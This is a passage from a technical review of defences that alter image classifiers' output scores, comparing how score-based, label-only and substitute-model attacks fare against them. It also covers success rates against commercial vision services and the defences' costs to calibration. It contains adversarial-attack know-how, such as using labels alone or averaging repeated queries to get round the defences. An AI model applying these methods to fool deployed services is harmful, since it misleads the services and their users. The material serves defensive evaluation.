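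The random version of DLD did almost exactly as well as the deterministic one. However, none of the four tactics repeats a query, so these experiments did not test the weakness that led Fu and colleagues to recommend the deterministic version.

They also varied DLD's settings, using a larger ℓ∞ budget of 0.07. The standard attack became noticeably stronger only when DLD used its high line for more than 90% of each interval. Reversal became effective when that share fell below 1.5%, because DLD is then almost the same as AAA-linear. Between these limits, the exact share mattered little. Interval length mattered more, and shorter intervals gave weaker protection, especially at large perturbation budgets.

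### Averaging and Pendulum against GCD

Javeri and colleagues tested GCD, RLS and AAA-sine against averaging and Pendulum on the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16. They used 1,000 images, ten replies per image for averaging, and $k = 10$ for Pendulum. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.94 | 40.53 | 40.53 |
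| RLS | 36.19 | 23.55 | 36.19 |
| GCD | 24.04 | 30.12 | 30.12 |

GCD has the lowest figure in the last column, and Javeri and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the three against an attacker who picks the better method. They do not state the norm for this table, but it is almost certainly ℓ∞. AAA and GCD return the same output each time a query is repeated, so averaging only wastes queries and should lower the success rate. Against AAA, the 21.94% success rate with averaging is below the standard Square Attack's 26.74% with the ℓ∞ budget but above its 10.90% with the ℓ2 budget. GCD's results show the same pattern.

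If the norm is ℓ∞, the standard attack succeeds more often against GCD than either adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about GCD would use the standard attack instead, so neither adaptation was a real test of this defence. Including the standard attack raises the highest success rate against GCD from 30.12% to 33.83%. GCD would still be ahead of AAA by about seven points and ahead of RLS by at least two, though a lead of only two points over RLS could be chance.

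Averaging is suited to attacking RLS, and Pendulum to attacking AAA. Javeri and colleagues correctly point out that averaging cannot remove a distortion that is the same every time. This explains why averaging fails against GCD, but it does not show that other methods would also fail. Pendulum relies on the returned margin rising where the true margin falls. With GCD, the two gradients were less than 90° apart on average, so the returned and true margins probably fall together in most places, and an attacker who reverses direction there would undo useful progress.

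The comparison may also make AAA look more effective than it is. Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image, but successful Pendulum attacks in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment took 2,946 on average with the same $k$. Allowing more queries would probably raise AAA's figure well above 40.53%.

An attack designed for GCD would have to account for its distinguishing feature, the use of the network's Jacobian. The attacker cannot compute the Jacobian but could estimate it with a substitute network trained on the target's outputs. QueryNet, the strongest attack on AAA in Chen and colleagues' experiments, already trains such substitutes. It would be simpler to run the explore tactic against GCD. If local minima in the returned gap stop Square Attack, an attacker who sometimes accepts a worse image could escape them while giving up less progress than Pendulum does.

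## Attacks that do without full scores, and tests on deployed services

An attacker who cannot trust the scores can ignore them and use the labels, which AAA, RLS, DLD and GCD all preserve. The protection these defences can give therefore depends on how many extra queries a label-only attack needs.

### Searching with labels alone

According to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), the main difficulty is that the label usually changes only when an image crosses a boundary between classes, so the attacker has to search close to one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The attacker first tries random noise or other images until the model returns a wrong label. A binary search between the original image and the misclassified one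 then finds the point where the label flips. The attacker then looks for directions in which the boundary is closer to the original, until the altered image fits the perturbation budget.

Label-only attacks differ mainly in how they choose new directions. HopSkipJump (2020) takes many small random steps from a point on the boundary and checks which leave the label wrong. It averages these steps, reversing those that restore the correct label, to estimate the most direct way into the wrong class. It then moves that way and uses another binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

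RayS (2020) does not estimate a direction. Like SignHunter, it assumes that every pixel value changes by the same amount, up or down, so the attacker only has to find the signs. The two-pixel example, with margin $4x_1^2 - 2x_2 + 0.5$ and a starting point of (0.5, 0.5), shows how this works:

- If the attacker raises both values by the same amount, the label never changes.
- If the attacker lowers the first value and raises the second, the label flips once each has changed by about 0.089.
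- If the attacker lowers both values, the label never changes.

The second option fits within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, so the attack succeeds without the attacker ever seeing a margin.

An attacker can't test the sign for each pixel value separately because a real image has too many of them. Guessing whole patterns of signs would not work either, because on a CIFAR-10 image only about one random pattern in 70 million has a cosine similarity of 0.1 or more with the gradient. RayS therefore flips the signs of large blocks first and then of smaller ones, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer.

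A later attack, ADBA, saves queries by testing two candidate patterns at the shortest distance found so far. If neither changes the label, the attacker can discard both without a binary search. RayS and ADBA start by raising every pixel value. DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, starts from a pattern based on the frequencies in the original image and on which frequencies networks are sensitive to, and choosing it takes no queries. DPAttack then flips groups of values that follow the pattern, because blocks of equal size would often mix values that need opposite signs.

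### How many queries the scores save

Liu and colleagues tested these attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 200 images. The table gives percentage success rates at four query limits. The last column is the average number of queries used by successful attacks at the highest limit. The DPAttack figures are for a version that adjusts the pattern's block size to each image.

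| Label-only attack | 100 queries | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15.0 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 21.0 | 210 |
| RayS | 25.0 | 70.5 | 89.5 | 100 | 522 |
| ADBA | 49.5 | 87.5 | 93.5 | 100 | 249 |
| DPAttack | 66.0 | 92.0 | 97.5 | 100 | 180 |

Chen and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues claim that label-only attacks need thousands of queries. That fits HopSkipJump, which succeeded on only about 20% of images even after 5,000 queries, but not RayS, which appeared two years before AAA and succeeded on half the images within 200 queries.

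Dashtbani and colleagues ran score-based attacks on the same type of network with the same perturbation budget and up to 10,000 queries. Square Attack (74 queries on average), SignHunter (314), Bandits (428) and NES (1,406) each succeeded on more than 99% of images, while ZO-signSGD (1,615) succeeded on only 79.18%. DPAttack averaged 180 queries, about 2.4 times as many as Square Attack but fewer than any of the others. The ratio is approximate because the two groups used different images and perhaps different weights.

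At a limit of 1,000 queries, access to scores adds little to an attack's success rate on this network. Javeri and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded on 99.47% of images without a defence, and DPAttack reached 97.5% using labels alone. Even a perfect label-preserving defence could lower the best attack's success rate by only about two percentage points. The reduction could be larger at lower query limits. With 20 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% of images, whereas Square Attack needed a median of only 11 queries in its developers' tests on ResNet-50. To enforce such a low limit, a service would need a different kind of defence, such as detecting attacks from query history.

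The published results for defences that alter scores look much less impressive beside these figures. In the ResNet-50 tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded on 59.55% of images against RLS with the default range. RayS, which RLS cannot affect, succeeded on 89.5% with a tenth of the query budget. Square Attack evidently made poor use of the defended network's output. The same applies to AAA-sine, where Square Attack succeeded on 47.06% of images within 1,000 queries in the test by Javeri and colleagues.

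The comparison is more favourable to output-level defences when the perturbation budget is small. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compare Square Attack with RamBo (2022), a label-only attack, on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 2,500 queries.

| ℓ2 budget | RamBo, labels only | Square Attack, true scores | Square Attack, AAA's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.78 | 18.75 | 92.63 |
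| 1.0 | 94.74 | 2.22 | 90.01 |
| 1.5 | 94.10 | 0.31 | 82.38 |
| 2.0 | 69.50 | 0.02 | 72.99 |
| 2.5 | 10.38 | 0.01 | 63.46 |

RamBo has almost no effect up to a budget of 1.5. Against AAA, however, it does slightly more damage than Square Attack at 2.0, and at 2.5 it reduces accuracy to 10.38%, so an attacker would do far better to ignore the scores. These last two rows do not support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that it is reasonable to concentrate on score-based attacks. A stronger label-only attack would probably overtake Square Attack at a smaller budget.

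Adversarial training can protect against label-only attacks because it moves the model's decision boundaries themselves. Liu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained WideResNets with up to 1,000 queries. RayS succeeded on 44.5% of ImageNet images and 20.5% of CIFAR-10 images, and the better version of DPAttack succeeded on only 50.5% and 22.5%.

### Boundary Defense against label-only attacks

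Dashtbani and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues and Fu and colleagues, do not claim that their defence stops label-only attacks.

Boundary Defense is an exception, because its noise is meant to mislead label-only attackers by changing labels near a decision boundary. The settings that Aithal and Li published are enough to calculate roughly whether this would work, but the calculation can't replace running an attack.

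Suppose the classifier scores a CIFAR-10 image 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog. The top score is below the threshold of 0.7, so the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score. Dog then comes first about 24% of the time, which can mislead a binary search. But the noise is fresh for every query, so the attacker can repeat the query and take the most common label. With nine replies, the majority is wrong only about 4% of the time. Further from the boundary, at scores of 0.69 and 0.31, the noise reverses the order only about 0.4% of the time, so the attacker needs to repeat only the queries closest to the boundary.

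On ImageNet, where the threshold is 0.3, the defence adds no noise when cat and dog share nearly all the probability, so the attacker can find the boundary between them exactly.

The noise can even help an untargeted attacker when the probability is spread over many classes. Suppose cat comes first with a score of 0.25 and the other 999 classes have scores close to zero. Each score receives separate noise, and the largest of 999 such noise values is typically about 0.32, so some other class overtakes cat about three times in four. An untargeted attacker who needs only one wrong answer can succeed without reaching the decision boundary. A targeted attacker gains little, because the class that comes first is rarely the target.

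Later papers test logit noise under the same name, and this noise also changes labels. Dashtbani and colleagues found that it reduced clean accuracy by 0.32 to 0.44 percentage points on three CIFAR-10 networks and by 2.2 points on ImageNet. They tested it only against score-based attacks, so their results do not show whether the label changes hinder a label-only attacker.

### Substitute models, with and without queries

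Label-preserving defences have no effect on a strict transfer attack either, because the attacker builds the adversarial example without querying the target.

Chen and colleagues regard transfer attacks as unfeasible in practice because the attacker needs the target's training data. Park, Miller and McLaughlin, in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, assume instead that pre-trained models for the same task are easy to obtain. This is plausible for everyday photographs, but less so for a specialised task with private data. Park and colleagues also identify the main weakness of transfer attacks, which is that if following the substitute's gradient does not fool the target, the attacker gets no feedback to correct the direction.

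The paper's own attack, SQBA, uses the target's labels for that correction. The attacker starts with an adversarial example built from the substitute's gradient, then repeatedly moves it closer to the original image. At each step, the attacker uses the substitute to generate several directions and keeps the one that allows the smallest change while the target's label stays wrong. When these directions stop helping, the attacker switches to HopSkipJump's random steps.

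Park and colleagues tested SQBA on CIFAR-10. Their limit on perturbation size is not directly comparable with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Target | Attack | Substitute | 100 queries | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | HopSkipJump | None | 1.2 | 33.2 | 60.5 |
| ResNet-18 | SQBA | GoogLeNet | 28.1 | 60.5 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-18 | SQBA | MobileNet-V2 | 38.4 | 66.1 | 82.0 |
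| MobileNet-V2 | HopSkipJump | None | 3.9 | 67.6 | 85.6 |
| MobileNet-V2 | SQBA | ResNet-18 | 72.0 | 91.1 | 97.6 |

The substitute helps most when the attacker can make few queries. On ResNet-18, the choice of substitute changes the success rate by ten percentage points at 100 queries and by three at 1,000, presumably because the target's labels gradually correct the substitute's errors. Liu and colleagues warn that these attacks become much less effective when the substitute and target have very different architectures or the images come from another domain.

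Several recent attacks combine labels with substitute models. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds information from substitutes to the search for a closer boundary. PARS-OPT, introduced in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, uses substitutes to improve its gradient estimates. The paper reports that PARS-OPT and a version without substitutes outperform 13 earlier methods. AAA, RLS, DLD and GCD would not hinder these attacks, because they leave the labels correct.

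QueryNet, by contrast, trains its substitutes on the scores. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues, it left AAA with 49.63% accuracy after 2,500 queries per image, a success rate of about 48%. Square Attack succeeded about 15% of the time.

Nearly all of QueryNet's successes against AAA came in the first 100 queries, and the other 2,400 lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Without a defence, those same 2,400 queries lowered accuracy from 13.50% to 0.03%. One explanation is that some adversarial examples built on the substitute models transfer immediately, while AAA's altered scores block the search on the remaining images.

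A limit of 100 queries per image understates how many replies QueryNet learns from. Chen and colleagues attribute its strength to the large number of test images it draws on. With 10,000 images, 100 queries each can supply up to a million replies for training its substitute models. Someone who wants to alter a single photograph would have to make those extra queries or find another substitute model. An attacker who suspects AAA could also train the substitutes on the labels alone, since AAA almost never changes them.

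### Attacks on commercial services

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, in their 2018 paper. The service returned scores for only some labels, and those scores did not add up to one. An attacker cannot recover true logit differences from these scores, but can still see whether the score of a chosen label rises or falls. That label has to stay on the returned list, so their targeted attack using partial scores starts from an image of the target class.

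Liu and colleagues tested four commercial services on random ImageNet photographs, using only labels. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, then the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Service | ADBA, ℓ∞ = 0.05 | DPAttack, ℓ∞ = 0.05 | ADBA, ℓ∞ = 0.1 | DPAttack, ℓ∞ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83 / 105 | 100 / 20 | 99 / 70 | 100 / 16 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53 / 28 | 100 / 19 | 68 / 26 | 100 / 16 |
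| Tencent | 33 / 26 | 75 / 20 | 56 / 35 | 97 / 16 |
| Baidu | 65 / 26 | 90 / 20 | 80 / 27 | 99 / 16 |

Li and colleagues paid $1.50 per 1,000 queries for a commercial service in 2020. At that price, 20 queries would cost three cents, so cost alone would deter few attackers.

The services seem easier to fool than ResNet-50, which DPAttack fooled on only 55% of images with up to 50 queries. Part of the difference may come from how success is defined. An ImageNet classifier chooses one of a thousand fixed classes, but a labelling service can give one photograph several correct labels, such as "dog", "terrier" and "grass". A small change to the image that moves "terrier" above "dog" changes the first label without making it wrong. If the test counts such changes as successes, the table overstates how often the services made real mistakes.

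Any of the four services could have been altering its scores with a label-preserving defence without affecting these results, because the attacks never use the scores.

Researchers disagree about how often attackers can get scores. Liu and colleagues say that some commercial systems withhold confidence values, for reasons including privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices. Chen and colleagues argue that a deployed classifier has to report its confidence so that people know when it is likely to be wrong. Access to scores probably varies by service, and output-level defences matter only where the service returns them.

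The papers that introduce AAA, RLS and DLD test them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, which assign one class to each image and return a full set of scores. If a service attaches several correct labels to a photograph, the photograph may have no single original class, and a small gap between the scores of its top two labels need not mean that it is close to being misclassified. A defence based on that gap would need a new definition of the margin before anyone could test it on such a service.

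## What altered scores cost honest users

A label-preserving defence does not reduce accuracy for users who read only the label, but many also rely on the scores being meaningful. A hospital may act on a prediction only when its confidence score is above a threshold, and send the rest to a doctor. Dashtbani and colleagues mention such medical decisions, as well as programs that use a small gap between the top two scores to recognise images unlike anything in the training data. Other users average the scores of several models.

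### Calibration and expected calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the images it labels with 80% confidence, 80% should have the correct label. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and calculates

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_m} (c_i - p_i)\Bigr|,$$

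where $p_i$ is the top score for image $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a classifier gives six images a confidence of 95% and gets five right. It should have got 5.7 right, so that bin is off by 0.7. It gives four more images a confidence of 60% and gets three right instead of 2.4, so that bin is off by 0.6. The expected calibration error (ECE) adds the sizes of these gaps, so overconfidence in one bin does not cancel underconfidence in another, and divides the total by the number of images. Here the ECE is 1.3/10, or 13%.

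A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful scores. A classifier that is right on 80% of images and gives each one a confidence of 80% has an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its scores to decide which images to check.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration. The model's owner divides all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, chosen to minimise calibration error on a separate set of images. With $T = 1.8$, the cat image's logits (5, 1, 0) become about (2.78, 0.56, 0), and its top score falls from 0.976 to 0.854, but the order of the classes stays the same.

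### Recalibrating and misleading at once

AAA pursues both aims by searching for logits $z$ that minimise

$$|M(z) - l_{\text{target}}| + \beta\,|\sigma(z) - p_{\text{target}}|.$$

Here $M(z)$ is the returned margin, $l_{\text{target}}$ is the misleading margin that AAA is designed to show, $\sigma(z)$ is the returned top score, and $p_{\text{target}}$ is the top score after temperature scaling. Chen and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 5.

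Adjusting the logits of lower-ranked classes can often meet both aims, because they affect the top score but not the margin. For the cat image, logits of (3, 1, 0) give AAA-linear's target margin of 2 and a top score of 0.844. If the temperature is 1.8, the target top score is 0.854, and lowering the fox logit from 0 to about −0.35 reaches it without changing the margin.

The table gives the ECE that Chen and colleagues measured, in per cent.

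| Network | No defence | Input noise | Adversarial training | AAA-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 3.52 | 6.32 | 11.00 | 2.46 |
| WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 5.42 | 5.79 | 5.03 | 4.30 |
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet | 8.37 | 8.93 | 5.74 | 7.38 |

AAA improved calibration on all three networks. Dashtbani and colleagues, a rival group, also found an improvement on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where AAA-sine lowered the ECE from 2.68% without a defence to 2.20%.

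But the table compares a recalibrated network with one that was not recalibrated. Chen and colleagues do not report the ECE of the same network with temperature scaling alone, which any owner could apply without AAA. Temperature scaling alone would probably do at least as well, because AAA's target is already the temperature-scaled score and the misleading margin can only pull the returned score away from it. In their tests of AAA's settings, choices that favoured the defence over calibration generally raised the ECE. Compared with a temperature-scaled network, AAA might therefore make calibration slightly worse instead of better.

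They also fitted the temperature on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and then evaluated on all 10,000, so the two sets seem to overlap. The overlap should matter little, because a single parameter fitted to 1,000 images can hardly overfit.

The average can also hide large errors on individual images. Suppose a ten-class network is close to a tie on one image, with a true margin of 0.5. AAA-linear's target margin for that image is 5.5, which puts the top score at 0.96 or higher, however the other nine classes share the rest. An exact solver would not give up any of that margin for a more accurate score, because that would increase the total error in the formula above. For an image with a true margin of 5.5, the same solver would return a top score of at most about 0.72. A user who sends every image scoring below 90% to a human would then send the clear case for review and accept the near tie.

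With ImageNet's thousand classes, the conflict is much milder. A margin of 5.5 is compatible with any top score from about 0.20 to 0.996, because the remaining probability can spread over many classes. AAA-sine also distorts near ties less. At its default settings, it returns a margin of 2.6 for a true margin of 0.5.

### A fixed threshold under RLS

RLS amounts to temperature scaling with a new random temperature for every query. Its default factors, from 0.5 to 10, correspond to temperatures from 2 down to 0.1.

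In a two-class model, an image with a margin of 1 has a true confidence of 73%. A factor of 0.5 reduces the returned margin to 0.5 and the confidence to 62%. If the next query draws a factor close to 10, the same image gets the same label with a confidence of over 99.99%.

Now suppose a user accepts any prediction above 90% confidence and sends the rest to a human. A confidence of 90% requires a returned margin of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so the image passes whenever the factor exceeds 2.2, which happens on 82% of queries. Out of 100 images like this one, all would go to the human with true scores, but about 82 would pass with RLS. If the original scores were well calibrated, about 22 of those 82 would have the wrong label.

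Mistakes in the other direction are rare. An image with a true margin of 4 falls below the 90% threshold on about 0.5% of queries, because about 95% of the factors are above 1 and raise the confidence.

RLS can change the final label when a user combines models. Suppose this model gives cat a true confidence of 73%, and a second, undefended model gives dog 90%. The average of their true scores is higher for dog. If RLS raises the first model's cat score above 90%, as it again does on 82% of queries, the average is higher for cat.

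Dashtbani and colleagues measured distortion and calibration for a ResNet-18 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They defined distortion as the ℓ2 distance between the original and returned score vectors. The table gives averages.

| Defence | ℓ2 distance | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.68 |
| Logit noise | 0.024 | 2.63 |
| Feature noise | 0.028 | 2.67 |
| Input noise (0.01) | 0.033 | 3.02 |
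| Input noise (0.02) | 0.087 | 4.54 |
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 0.022 | 4.01 |
| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0.027 | 4.48 |

With its default range, RLS has the lowest average distance but one of the highest calibration errors. The distance is small because most CIFAR-10 images already have a top score near 1, which a larger factor barely changes. The calibration error is high because RLS nearly always pushes scores towards overconfidence on images the model is unsure about. Logit noise moves scores both up and down, so much of its effect cancels out within each bin, although individual users still get noisy scores.

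This network is right on 95.53% of images, so reporting 100% confidence every time would give it an ECE of 4.47%. The wide range produces almost the same ECE, 4.48%, so its scores evidently give the user almost no information beyond the label. The error looks modest only because the network is seldom wrong. The ImageNet WideResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues used is right on 77.11% of images, so constant 100% confidence would give it an ECE of about 23%.

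Dashtbani and colleagues recommend RLS mainly where the top label matters more than the confidence. Elsewhere, they suggest further calibration or a carefully chosen range of factors. A narrower range would help honest users but also give the attacker more consistent scores.

### Similar images with different scores under DLD

Unlike RLS, DLD always returns the same scores for the same image, but it can give very different scores to two almost identical images.

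For a two-class model, true margins of 5.50 and 5.55 both give a confidence of 99.6%. With the default settings, DLD puts the smaller margin on its low line and returns 0.15, a confidence of 54%. It puts the larger one on its high line and returns about 5.69, a confidence of 99.7%. Two consecutive frames of a video could differ by this much, and a system with a 90% threshold would accept one and reject the other.

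Fu and colleagues note that the interval length, 6 by default, limits the effect on confidence. The limit is loose because, with two classes, a margin of 6 is the difference between a tie and 99.75% confidence. They do not measure calibration or the distance between true and returned scores, but they note that using the high line more often keeps the scores closer to the original. That would reduce the number of confident images that get low scores.

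### How much probability each defence moves

Javeri and colleagues measured distortion by the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the scores. Because the scores always add up to 1, the total gained by some classes equals the total lost by others, so half the ℓ1 distance is the probability that the defence moves between classes. For example, AAA-linear without calibration changes the cat image's scores from (0.976, 0.018, 0.007) to (0.844, 0.114, 0.042). The distance is about 0.26, so the defence has moved 13% of the probability.

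The next table gives their results for 1,000 ImageNet images. The last column is half the average distance.

| Defence | Smallest distance | Average | Largest | Average probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.03 | 5.5% |
| Logit noise | 0.00 | 0.26 | 1.77 | 13% |
| AAA-sine | 0.00 | 0.28 | 1.60 | 14% |
| RLS | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.74 | 16.5% |
| GCD | 0.07 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 29% |

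GCD's largest change is smaller than those of logit noise, AAA and RLS, but its average change is by far the highest. It also noticeably altered the scores for every image, whereas the other defences left some scores almost unchanged. If most of the moved probability comes from the top class, an original confidence near 100% would typically be returned as around 70%. A user with a 90% threshold would then have to choose a new one. GCD is deterministic, so repeated queries would give consistent results with the new threshold, but Javeri and colleagues report no calibration error to show how well it could work.

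Under the ℓ1 distance, every change to the scores counts as damage, even one that makes the confidence more accurate, so temperature scaling would also produce a positive distance. This matters little for the AAA figure, because Javeri and colleagues ran AAA with a temperature of 1, which switches off the recalibration.

GCD's average distance exceeds its budget of 0.5, probably because GCD divides the scores by their sum only after applying the budget. Suppose the true scores are (1, 0). Raising the second score by 0.5 uses the whole budget and gives (1, 0.5). Dividing by 1.5 gives (0.67, 0.33), which is 0.67 from the true scores.

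If all the scores are non-negative, dividing by the sum can at most double the distance, to 1.0, so it cannot account for the maximum of 1.25. The swap that restores the original label cannot account for it either, because giving the larger score back to the original top class never increases the distance. The numerical solver may have exceeded the budget on some images or produced negative values before the division. Whatever the cause, a service that promises its users a limit on distortion would have to enforce it on the final scores.

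### Lost accuracy and computing time

In the tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, input noise with a strength of 0.02 reduced accuracy by 3.44 percentage points on ResNet-18, raising the error rate from about 4.5% to 7.9%. The loss was 3.95 points on a WideResNet-28-10, 2.1 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and only 0.51 on VGG-16. Halving the strength reduced these losses to between 0.11 and 1.06 points. Feature noise reduced accuracy by 0.2 points on ImageNet but by 2.99 on VGG-16.

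Fu and colleagues report that input noise with a strength of 0.02 caused the network to misclassify 2.5% to 4.3% of their ImageNet images before any attack. The undefended network had classified all of these images correctly, so noise could only introduce errors. The net loss on ordinary images is probably smaller.

RLS, DLD and GCD do not reduce accuracy. Javeri and colleagues found that AAA lowered it by up to 0.3 percentage points, or three images in 1,000, presumably because its solver is approximate. Adversarial training reduces accuracy for honest users far more. Chen and colleagues measured losses of 8 to 14 points.

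RLS and DLD add negligible computation, since they need only a few arithmetic operations per query. AAA increases the time per image by 14% because it runs 100 optimisation rounds. With 60 rounds, the increase was about 8%, protection against a short attack was the same, and ECE was slightly higher, at 2.66%. These times are averages over 10,000 images, which the computer must have processed in large batches to reach such speeds. A service that answers one image at a time has to run all the rounds for that image alone, so the delay could be much longer. Dashtbani and colleagues raise a similar concern about applications that need very fast answers, such as self-driving cars.

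Javeri and colleagues estimate that GCD adds about 15% to inference time. That seems low, because differentiating through the network usually takes at least as long as computing the output, and GCD also has to run its numerical search. Unlike the time AAA adds, the time needed to differentiate grows with the size of the network.
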